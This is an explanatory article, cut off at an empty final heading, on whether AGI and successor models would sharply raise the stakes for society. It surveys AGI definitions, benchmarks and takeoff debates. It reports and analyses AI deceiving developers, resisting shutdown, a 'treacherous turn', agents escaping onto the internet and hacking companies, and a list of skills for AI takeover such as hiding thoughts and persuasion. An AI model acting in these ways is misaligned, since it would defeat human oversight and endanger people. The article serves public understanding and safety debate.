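# Whether successor AI models and artificial general intelligence would sharply raise the stakes for society

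## What successor systems, AGI and a step change are

A successor system is an AI model that comes after the best one now in use and is more capable. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ a good deal. Since 2023, researchers, companies and campaigners have argued about whether such systems would bring a step change for society, meaning that how people build, release and regulate them would matter far more than it does for current models. The basis for comparison keeps changing because each successor becomes the new current model.

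The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) on 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, though other AI work could continue. The signatories wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and a government moratorium if the laboratories refused. In that time, developers and independent experts would write shared safety rules, with outside audits. The letter gathered 31,810 signatures, but the laboratories did not pause.

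A few weeks before the pause letter, OpenAI, the maker of GPT-4, published *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It acknowledged that some people in the field thought the risks of AGI "and successor systems" fictitious, but said the company would "operate as if these risks are existential", meaning that they could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. By "successor systems" OpenAI meant whatever comes after AGI, which is narrower than the usual sense. The company planned to release steadily stronger models so that people could learn to live with them "while the stakes are relatively low". It added that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced projects to limit how fast they increased their computing power. The pause letter quoted that sentence and replied that the point was now. Both texts held that more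 would be at stake with each stronger model, but they disagreed about whether the model after GPT-4 was already near enough to the danger to justify stopping.

### From GPT-4 to GPT-6.2

GPT-5 came out on 7 August 2025, and 9to5Mac reports that GPT-5.1 followed in November and GPT-5.2 in December. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI on puzzles people find manageable, publishes a table of results for models from all the large developers. *Results* dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November 2026 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November. Those two are the strongest public models as of December 2026, so a successor system now means one that surpasses them.

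Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a model's capabilities have changed. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scored 150, about 2.5 points above the previous record. The later releases with decimal version numbers, up to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, added nearly 12 points.

Developers train these models in stages. In the first, pretraining, the model processes a huge amount of text and learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. At every position, it assigns a probability to each possible token. The training program then calculates a penalty of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is about 0.11 if *p* was 0.9, and 2.3 if it was 0.1. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this a huge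 number of times. The average penalty on text the model has not seen is its pretraining loss, and lower is better. In the later stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the results, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. This works well for code that must pass tests and mathematics with checkable answers. OpenAI used this method to train its earlier model o3 to search the web and use software tools while reasoning.

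A successor can improve through either stage of training, so progress can continue even if one stage stalls. In 2025, some people in the field believed that pretraining could yield little further improvement. Fortune (2025) reported that they were surprised when Google credited pretraining with part of the improvement in Gemini 3 Pro, and OpenAI soon did the same for GPT-5.2. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model in its largest run yet, on more than 100,000 specialised chips, and for the first time gave other models a significant role in supervising the training.

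### What counts as AGI

The physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, coined it independently in 2001. Definitions have multiplied since. *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after the release of o3, groups them by whether they are based on a system's effect on the world, its inner workings, or its behaviour in controlled tests, and finds a serious flaw in each kind.

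The best-known definition of AGI by its effects comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Such a system would clearly be important, but whether a system meets the definition depends on the economy as well as the machine. For example, a medical researcher's job includes running trials on people. If society doesn't let AI systems run such trials unsupervised, no AI system can do the whole job, however able it is. The definition could instead cover what a system could do if people let it. But that is hard to know before someone has put the system to work, because a laboratory copy of an office or hospital may leave out the very complications that would make the system fail.

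Definitions by inner workings ask whether a machine thinks as people do. Gubrud wanted systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", and the philosopher John Searle used the name "strong AI" for the idea that a suitably programmed computer really understands. Neither gives an engineer much to measure. The most developed cognitive account now is by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, written at Google DeepMind. From psychology and neuroscience they take ten faculties:

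- perception, attention, learning, memory and reasoning;
- generation, meaning the production of speech, text or actions;
- metacognition, which is knowledge and control of one's own thinking;
- executive functions such as planning and holding back an impulse;
- problem solving and social cognition, which combine the others.

For each faculty, evaluators would give the same tasks to the system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The tasks would be private, so they couldn't have appeared in the system's training data. The result would be a profile showing what share of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues take their vocabulary from the study of minds, but they deliberately measure only what a system accomplishes, not how it does so.

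*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses test performance to define AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues take ten broad abilities from a standard theory of human intelligence and adapt the tests psychologists use on people. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing, and 7 points out of 10 for reasoning about new problems, where GPT-4 got none. Both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories, and a model that still scored zero there but was perfect at everything else would reach 90%. The project's website presents the same two models, so the comparison ends with GPT-5. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that the score measures human-level thinking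 and does not directly predict how much work AI will automate.

Each of these definitions sets a single threshold. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, instead proposed a series of levels, and separated breadth (how many kinds of task a system can do) from performance (how well it does them, compared with skilled adults). An "Emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or somewhat better. "Competent" means at least the median skilled adult, "Expert" the 90th percentile, "Exceptional" the 99th, and "Superhuman" better than everyone. A general system is rated at the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so excellent results on a few tasks do not raise its rating. Morris and colleagues rated the chatbots of 2023 as Emerging. They thought most existing definitions of AGI corresponded to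 Competent and the one in OpenAI's charter to Exceptional. Much of the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived is about which level should count as AGI.

### One model, several verdicts

Judgments about whether a model is AGI can differ widely, as they did for GPT-6 Astra, the September 2026 model from which GPT-6.2 Astra descends. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker NVIDIA, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither man named a definition or a test.

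GPT-6 Astra does not meet the charter's definition of AGI, or at least has not been shown to. OpenAI's own figures, in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026), give the model 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists under professional work. The AutomationBench score is more than double that of GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous flagship, but it is far from showing that the model outperforms people at most paid work, which no benchmark could establish.

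*AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (Musser, 2026) reports disagreement among people who care about how a machine thinks. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, holds that a truly intelligent system would not need to read the whole internet first. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term, found that Astra did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it was faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google thinks AGI arrived years ago with the first large language models, because predicting text takes so much knowledge of the world that a system which masters it can attempt almost anything.

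Current AI comes closest to qualifying as AGI on tests of behaviour. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from ARC Prize, puts a system in small, unfamiliar games without instructions, and the system has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 99.9% and, in one series of runs, needed fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of the levels. Those results come from a set-up that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves. With a plainer set-up, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, the best score was 62.7%, and ARC Prize thinks a real AGI should manage with the plainer one. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games are closed and predictable, unlike the real world.

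Astra is clearly past the Emerging level on Morris and colleagues' scale. Whether it is Competent depends on how it compares with the median skilled adult across most cognitive tasks, and measuring that would require a much broader standard test than any of these.

Very little now depends on whether a model is called AGI. Reaching AGI once had consequences under OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, but by the time of the Astra launch it no longer did. At the launch briefing, Brockman called the term a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to Siegler (2026) in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. So it's more useful to ask what would change, and by how much, than whether a given model is AGI.

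### Three claims inside "step change"

A step change is a rise much larger than the earlier trend would predict. People use the phrase for a jump in what AI can do, in its effects on society, or in how much present decisions matter. These are different claims, but people often treat evidence for one as evidence for another.

AI capability can jump without much change in society. In July 2026, GPT-5.6's best score on ARC-AGI-3 was 7.78%, and Claude Opus 5 reached about 30% later that month. Astra scored far above both in September, even with the plain set-up, and ARC Prize called the model a "step-function change" in capability. But better scores on a set of puzzles don't immediately change how a hospital or a law firm works. Someone first has to build a product, check its errors, train the staff and settle who is liable.

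The effects of AI can also jump without any leap in capability, because how widely a model is used depends on how it is distributed, its price and what it is allowed to do. When Apple released its operating systems in autumn 2025, ChatGPT requests made through Siri and Apple's writing tools switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5, so the timing of Apple's update determined when those users got the new model. A fall in price could similarly increase the effects of a year-old model, as could a regulator's decision to let AI systems sign off on routine cases.

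Decisions can become more important even while AI capability and its effects change smoothly. In its 2023 plan, OpenAI described the first AGI as a point on a continuum but still expected the stakes to become enormous. Similarly, water in a reservoir can rise by the same few centimetres every day, but the decision about the sluice gates matters most in the days before the water reaches the top of the dam. Decisions can also matter more before a model has had any effects. Before the public had used Astra, OpenAI delayed the model for extra safety tests because of what it might let attackers do.

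A model could be a real leap, spread fast and change office work across a whole country while the stakes of most decisions about it stayed moderate, provided firms and governments could reverse their mistakes. Showing that the next model is a leap, or that it will transform an industry, is therefore not enough to show that it calls for extraordinary caution.

### What raises the stakes

The stakes of a decision are, strictly, the difference between the outcomes of the choices people actually have. An enormous change that would happen whatever anyone did has no stakes in this sense, though it may matter a great deal.

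The stakes depend on the size of the possible outcomes, but also on speed and reversibility, which determine how many chances people get to correct an error. Suppose a bad decision does harm at a rate of *r* a month, and people take *T* months to notice and undo it. The loss is *r* × *T*. If a new system does ten months of harm in one while courts, regulators and companies react no faster than before, the same decision does ten times as much harm. If nobody can undo it, the loss keeps growing, and even a modest *r* eventually produces a very large one. Real harms are rarely this steady, but faster harm and slower correction still increase the loss. Reversibility is probably where the disagreement about AGI is sharpest. OpenAI said it released models gradually to avoid situations in which society has only one chance to get things right, and the signatories of the pause letter feared that the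 race between laboratories was leading to such a situation.

The main positions differ on which of these quantities would change, and how abruptly. One view is that AGI would take over AI research, and that capability would then grow faster than people could respond. Others expect no single decisive model, but think each gain in capability adds so much to the possible benefits and harms that the stakes still rise steeply. Sceptics doubt that any model will be a turning point, because AI changes society only as fast as people adopt it, and people can keep choosing how much power to give it.

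## The view that AGI would start a runaway acceleration

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, formerly chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team, imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could then design one better still. Good called this an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". People often omit this condition when they quote him, as organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* does, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom included it in *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Bookmate reproduces.

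Good wrote that human survival depended on building such a machine early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would do so before the twentieth century ended, a forecast that SuperintelligenceRecord, a website that logs such predictions, lists as wrong. Many people who use his argument today conclude instead that survival depends on waiting until someone knows how to meet his condition.

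Bostrom's book explained why a machine might not be docile by default. He argued that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final aim, so greater intelligence would not by itself make a machine benevolent. Most aims would also give it reason to acquire resources and to prevent people from switching it off. A weak machine with bad aims would do best to cooperate until it was strong enough to stop cooperating, a switch Bostrom called a treacherous turn. The worry is therefore that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field, might be misaligned, meaning that it would pursue aims its developers or users did not intend.

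*The Problem*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in February 2025, is the bleakest current statement of the case. MIRI is a non-profit that has studied the question for two decades, and its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments step in aggressively and soon. Two of its leading figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, made the same case in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their thesis covers only a superintelligence built "using anything remotely like current techniques", as quoted in The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn*. MIRI thinks safe designs are possible in principle, but that nobody is close to having one.

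### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents the argument as a dated story, meant as a forecast and not as advice. A fictional American company automates its coding early in 2027, hands more and more of its research to AI, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. Staff find signs that their best model is deceiving them, and a small committee has to decide whether to keep using it while a Chinese rival is close behind. In one ending, the committee slows down and goes back to models whose reasoning people can read. In the other, it keeps using the model, and in 2030 the AI kills everyone because people are in the way of its factories and solar panels.

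Their single most likely year for AGI was 2027, though their median estimates were somewhat later, and they have since revised the dates in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to 75%. In April 2026, they nonetheless moved their forecast for full coding automation more than a year earlier in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), mainly because coding agents had improved faster than they expected. In August, they moved it slightly earlier again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

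The largest change came in November, after METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect that in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down, a company will probably have AI researchers it would choose over the best human team working without AI. Slower benchmark progress is compatible with faster acceleration because the two are different measures. The acceleration matters more to this argument but is less certain, as METR would not be surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times.

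The same report prompted new predictions from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected a more gradual change. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

The story and the essays behind it rely on five premises, and the conclusion does not depend on all of them equally.

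### 1. AI becomes able to do AI research

AI research is cognitive work that involves reading papers, having ideas, writing code and judging results. If AGI means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, it almost follows by definition that AGI could do AI research. But a model could match the typical professional in most fields and still lack abilities that the few best researchers have.

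Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, believes an AI that develops its own successor could exist within two years, possibly sooner. In *Import AI 458*, he compares such an AI to a 3D printer that can print itself a finer print head without any outside technology.

If AI never gets that far, recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, does not start. But human researchers, with growing help from AI, got from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2 Astra in under four years, and they might still reach superintelligence. The dangers in the later premises would remain, but people would have more time to prepare for them.

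### 2. The gains outrun diminishing returns

Ideas get harder to find as a field matures, so better researchers do not guarantee faster progress. Runaway acceleration requires each gain in AI's research ability to speed up the work by more than the growing difficulty slows it down.

MIRI expects a runaway acceleration mostly because software is much easier to change than brains. The human birth canal limited how large our brains could evolve to be, whereas developers can sometimes give an AI ten times the computing power just by connecting ten times as many chips. They can also redesign a system that is already in use. These are good reasons to think AI has a lot of room to improve, but they give little evidence of how quickly it would improve, and manufacturers would still have to make the chips.

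If returns diminish too quickly, AI research would speed up for a while and then settle down. How reassuring people find this depends on how they think the extra time could be used. When Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) posted *The Problem* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter objected that its argument depends on a very fast takeoff. With, say, three years between the first AI that can do research and superintelligence, developers could study several generations of increasingly strong models, and governments could react to the findings. MIRI would answer that no number of weaker models provides the test that matters, as discussed under the fifth premise.

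### 3. The result far exceeds human ability

MIRI sees no reason for AI to stop at the human level, and points to the board game Go. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten even the weakest professionals in a match to never losing one to the best. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without studying any human games. AI also has hardware advantages, since transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire.

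As a minimum, MIRI suggests imagining a small nation of brilliant scientists who think ten thousand times faster than people, and so do about two hundred years of thinking each week. MIRI accepts that technology would advance more slowly than this, because experiments take time. But it expects such minds to plan carefully so that they need fewer experiments, and to prefer very small machines or engineered microbes, which can be tested and multiplied quickly.

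Go is probably a poor guide to how fast this would happen in science. AlphaGo Zero could play itself millions of times and got a clear result from every game, but a biologist may wait years to learn whether a drug works. *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) extends this objection to predictions of human extinction. Kaveh, a physicist, accepts that superintelligence is possible but thinks people who predict extinction treat the world like a chessboard, on which the better player always wins. Kaveh argues that hauling enough material to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, and that secretly preparing a worldwide attack would be close to impossible.

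This is a strong objection to the dates in *AI 2027*'s worse ending. It is a weaker objection to the broader claim that people could lose control, because a system that people depend on and can't switch off wouldn't need to act quickly.

If AI instead levelled off near the ability of the best human experts, there could still be millions of copies, enough to transform the economy and concentrate a great deal of power. But the copies could not outthink everyone trying to supervise them, so people would have a much better chance of noticing and fixing errors.

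### 4. Nobody can yet set its aims reliably

MIRI first argues that a superintelligence would pursue goals. Completing a long and difficult task requires persisting through one obstacle after another, which is most of what it means to have a goal. The chess program Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but it adapts to every move and keeps playing to win. For an AI pursuing a goal in the real world, a person who tries to shut it down or change the goal would be one more obstacle.

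On this view, the goal would probably be the wrong one. *Why ASI alignment is hard* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) argues that people can't specify exactly what they want, build exactly what they specify, or know exactly what they have built. Training rewards behaviour that evaluators can see, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. MIRI compares this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes and gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste served the purpose well until people invented junk food. Training also relies on people judging the results, which they can't do once a model's plans are too complex for them to follow.

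Evolution is an imperfect comparison because developers, unlike evolution, can choose the training data, examine the model and start again. The blogger at Bayesian Investor accepts that AI can exceed human abilities and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethally dangerous, but thinks alignment is considerably easier than MIRI does. He regards a halt as expensive and risky, and puts most of his hope in strategies that don't need one.

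Rohin Shah, who works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, has given a more specific reason for worrying less. He expects companies to train models mostly on tasks that last a week, or at most a month. He argues that taking over the world would bring no benefit in that time, so models would not learn to try it. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, told 80,000 Hours, which runs a podcast on AI risk, that this argument is completely wrong. They disagree partly about whether a model trained on short tasks would acquire only short-term aims. People who learn to plan at school also plan beyond the next exam, but it is unclear how far that comparison applies to AI.

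The stakes could rise abruptly even if AI were perfectly obedient. Reliably setting a superintelligence's aims would remove the main extinction risk in this argument, but the intelligence explosion would still happen, and someone would decide which aims to set. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, lists other questions that would come up, including the rights of digital beings, who gets newly valuable resources in space, and whether AI improves or distorts public reasoning. Forethought expects these questions to arrive much faster than institutions can deliberate.

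### 5. People could not correct a serious error afterwards

Engineers usually succeed through trial and error. If a method has a 30% chance of working each time, and engineers can try again after a failure, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. If the first failure rules out further attempts, the chance is 30%. Engineers also learn from each failure, so they do better over repeated attempts than the 97% figure suggests, which makes losing those attempts even worse.

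MIRI argues that people must succeed at aligning a superintelligence on the "first critical try". Developers can correct today's models because these models cannot stop them. It will first matter whether the earlier methods really worked when a model can stop them. Testing weaker models doesn't settle this, because a model with good aims and one waiting for an opportunity would both behave well while they had no chance of taking over. MIRI compares such tests to judging whether someone would abuse great power by watching them play a board game. A scientific theory could in principle predict how a model would behave once it had the chance, but the only complete test of the theory would be to give a superintelligence that chance.

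People who hold this view therefore expect the stakes to jump suddenly at some point, as well as rise. Once a system can prevent people from stopping it, nothing limits how long the damage continues. A small increase in capability could be enough to give a system that ability.

Soares said on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an AI tries to escape in the laboratory now, it "definitely isn't close to succeeding". That has become less true since OpenAI's agents got out onto the internet in the spring and were hacking other companies by July, as Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) describe in an anniversary post named after their book. People could still stop the agents, investigate and learn from the errors. MIRI's claim is about the first error after which people can't do this.

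The best reply to the first-attempt argument is that there may be no sharp line between models that people can correct and those they can't. If models improve in small steps, the strongest model that people can still correct will be very similar to the next one, so tests on it should be informative. A model might also be able to resist some kinds of correction but not others, or resist for a day but not a month. A fast intelligence explosion would weaken this reply by making the steps larger. The reply would also be weaker if a model could recognise when it had a real opportunity to resist, because its behaviour could then change a lot even if its abilities had changed only a little.

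In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment before superintelligence arrives*, Reed (2026) reports that Irving expects what Reed calls a "phase shift" when models move beyond human intelligence. Irving thinks the companies' plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they would survive the transition to superintelligence.

Without this last premise, there would be no break. Very capable, badly aligned AI could still do terrible harm, but people would be able to try again, and the stakes would rise with capability as they do for other dangerous technologies.

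### The hopeful version

The same acceleration could do enormous good. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, imagined millions of copies of an AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, which he called "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He predicted they could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10. That could mean preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, eliminating most cancer and doubling the human lifespan.

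Amodei's tenfold speed-up is far below the ten-thousandfold thinking speed in MIRI's example because he gives more weight to processes that intelligence cannot speed up. Cells take time to grow, clinical trials need patients, and laws and habits change slowly. He rejected the idea that AI would transform the world in days. But even a tenfold speed-up would sharply increase the effects of AI, and delaying it would mean that people die of diseases AI could have cured.

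People who hope for great benefits from AGI often also fear disaster. Clark thinks building AI is one of the best ways for humanity to advance, but he also sees plausible scenarios in which AI kills everyone. He would probably welcome a slowdown if countries could coordinate it, but he does not expect them to. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei himself called for companies to "slow the pace" at which they improve their models.

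### Two warnings from autumn 2026

In his 3 October TIME essay, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He thinks what people do in the next two to ten years will determine the outcome, and he wants to pause AI development now.

One of his two main reasons concerns the abilities AI would need. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises his list of four skills: hacking, to take over other computers and move between them; persuasion, to get people to act for it; hiding its thoughts, which he says is increasingly common in the most capable models; and planning and coordination between agents. Companies deliberately train for abilities very close to these. The list covers how an AI could do it. Why it would do so still depends on the premise about aims. The list partly answers Kaveh, because none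 of the four skills requires the AI to build its own industry first.

Irving's other reason is that researchers still disagree about several of the most basic questions in AI safety, and he doesn't expect them to settle these until it is too late to change course. His 50% reflects that disagreement and is not a precise calculation. MIRI warns against assuming that an outcome is as likely as not just because nobody knows the details. A lottery ticket will either win or lose, for example, but its chance of winning isn't 50%. Sceptics could make a similar complaint about Irving's estimate, since the evidence might favour one side of a debate even while it remains unresolved.

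The gap between Irving's figure and MIRI's is smaller than it looks. Superintelligence could arrive without a research loop, so the conclusion may need only the last three premises. If so, each premise would have to be about 97% likely, given the ones before it, for the conclusion to reach 90%, but only about 79% likely for it to reach 50%. Irving's case for a pause needs even less, only that the risk is substantial and that decisive evidence would come too late to act on. He also thinks a slowdown is more feasible than people assume, because fewer than ten people, including company heads and national leaders, could bring one about if they agreed.

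Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned about superintelligence on 22 November, after an Anthropic employee published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis produced with Claude. Giella (2026) reports in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* that Wang thinks superintelligence is coming soon and that humanity's response over the next year will have great consequences. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement", or over a superintelligence "1000x smarter and more capable than humans in every field".

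Wang criticised the industry's "lazy thinking" in treating superintelligence as inevitable, and said society should not accept a "handover" to AI. He did not predict that people would lose control, and his position is milder than MIRI's because he thinks companies can choose a different path and still build something that gives people more power over their lives.

Wang's company, Meta, is trying to build superintelligence. In August its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that delivering superintelligence to everyone was the best way to a good future, and that he was surprised AI developers' talk was so "filled with doom". But Wang said Zuckerberg had also called on every laboratory, including Meta's, to use the vast majority of its computing power to serve people and customers instead of pursuing recursive self-improvement. That would slow the research loop even if no one had yet settled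 whether a superintelligence could be aligned.

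## The view that stakes rise steeply without a single threshold

People who expect enormous change without one decisive model think the stakes will rise steeply because many modest improvements add up quickly. They often agree with MIRI about how capable AI could become, but disagree about how much will already have changed by then, and so about how much practice people will have had in dealing with AI.

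### Transformative AI

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was about to make AI risk a major priority, and it wanted a term for AI that would matter enough whether or not it resembled a human mind. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. He added a more detailed definition, which AI could meet in any of three ways:

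- by doing everything human scientists do, without their help, to develop a technology that drives such a transition;
- by doing the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, or more than half of all wages, at roughly what people cost;
- by driving the transition itself, as surveillance systems or autonomous weapons might.

AI could be transformative without being AGI. For example, a system that reads the scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and designs experiments might greatly speed up research, even if it was bad at other work. Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at at least 10%. He relied heavily on long conversations with three fairly junior researchers, including Amodei, and warned that they were not a representative sample.

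The definition is stricter than many readers realise. Muehlhauser (2019) reported in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"* that most people who came across the definition misunderstood it. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) notes that people in business were already comparing AI to electricity, and that AI surveillance might permanently strengthen authoritarian governments. It holds that even these effects fall far short of an industrial revolution.

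### Continuous takeoff

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from having a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that it would probably be continuous. A slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. AI just short of incredibly capable would already transform the economy and warfare almost as much as incredibly capable AI would. The most capable systems would therefore arrive in a world that earlier ones had already changed.

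The test he proposed is whether world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, roughly six times the usual rate. The world economy has never grown that fast, even though people call this scenario a "slow" takeoff.

The research group AI Impacts applied the same test to estimates of past world output, looking for times when output doubled in some number of years without first doubling over a period four times as long. This seems to have happened only before 3000 BC. The industrial revolution was gradual by this test, so a change can be continuous and still be transformative in Karnofsky's sense.

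Christiano's warning this autumn that AI could take over within six to twelve months is hard to reconcile with his own test. World output has come nowhere near doubling in the past four years, so such an early takeover would come without the economic warning he had expected. That would be closer to Yudkowsky's long-standing prediction of ordinary growth almost until the end. But the lack of an economic warning doesn't show that capability has jumped. A comment in *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a discussion of a sceptical essay by Eli Dourado, points out that AI could improve gradually without much effect on the economy.

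A jump could still come from a new kind of AI that works much better than today's language models. A reply to the essay *Foom and Doom 1* argues that Christiano's reasoning would apply to such an AI too. Someone with far more computing power would probably have used the new approach to automate much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming computer.

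### How a smooth curve produces an abrupt effect

Suppose an AI can do a task for $1,000 that a person does for $100, and its cost falls tenfold a year. Hardly anyone uses it at first. After one year it costs the same as the person, and after two it costs $10, a tenth of what the person costs. The AI can therefore go from doing almost none of this work to doing most of it within about two years, even though its cost falls at a steady rate. Someone who tracked only use would see a sudden leap that they could have predicted from the cost.

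Firms would switch to the AI at different times because their costs differ. If some pay $30 for the task and others $300, and the AI's cost falls tenfold each year, it becomes cheaper for the second group after about six months and for the first after about eighteen. If its cost only halved each year, the gap between the two groups would be more than three years. If someone also has to spend $60 worth of time checking each result of a task that firms now pay $100 for, the AI becomes cheaper about five months later and never saves more than 40%.

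Prices have fallen at close to the rate in this example. Forethought calculates that using GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and that less than three years later a better model cost about $0.04, a 500-fold drop. This drop is for a fixed level of ability, though, and a harder task may take many more tokens.

Reliability can have the same effect as cost. If a job has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time will finish fewer than 1% of jobs. At 99% it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% about 90%.

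*A slow takeoff might still look fast* makes a similar point about the whole economy, which it divides into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of output and grows tenfold a year, while the rest grows by 3%. Total output grows by about 4% in the first year, 12% in the second and 80% in the third. The first one-year doubling begins before any four-year doubling is complete, so this economy fails Christiano's test even though the AI part grows at a constant rate.

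### What Google DeepMind assumes

Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), assumes a more limited kind of continuity, in which general capabilities rise fairly smoothly as developers add computing power, data and research effort. It assumes nothing about how fast this will happen in calendar time. If recursive self-improvement made research effort grow explosively, capabilities could leap within months and still rise smoothly relative to those inputs.

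The assumption lets them plan for abilities that could plausibly appear over the next few increases in scale, and correct the plan as they test it. Without it, they would have to prepare for an arbitrarily powerful system at any moment. They think that if AI went in a single step from chatbots to making all human economic activity obsolete, developers would very likely have missed some major problem.

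The plan can still work with some jumps in ability, as long as models don't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in one step, surprises are rare enough for developers to deal with, and each jump is confined to a narrow ability. A narrow jump matters less because the system's other weaknesses still limit it. GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 looks too large by this standard, but its much lower score on AutomationBench suggests that its abilities did not all jump as far.

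Shah and colleagues expect large general jumps to be rare because thousands of researchers work on many different problems. If progress requires solving all of them, a breakthrough on one leaves the others as bottlenecks. If the problems are alternatives, slower progress on the rest dilutes the breakthrough's effect. But they acknowledge that some threshold, such as a certain level of coherent reasoning, could unlock many abilities at once. Outsiders could also discover a technique that makes an already released model much stronger, which would give its users abilities that nobody had tested for safety.

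This kind of continuity is of limited use if AI research becomes too fast for people to follow. Shah and colleagues accept that AI would then have to do much of the safety work as well. Developers would need AI they could trust with that work before they could no longer keep up.

### Ten challenges in a decade

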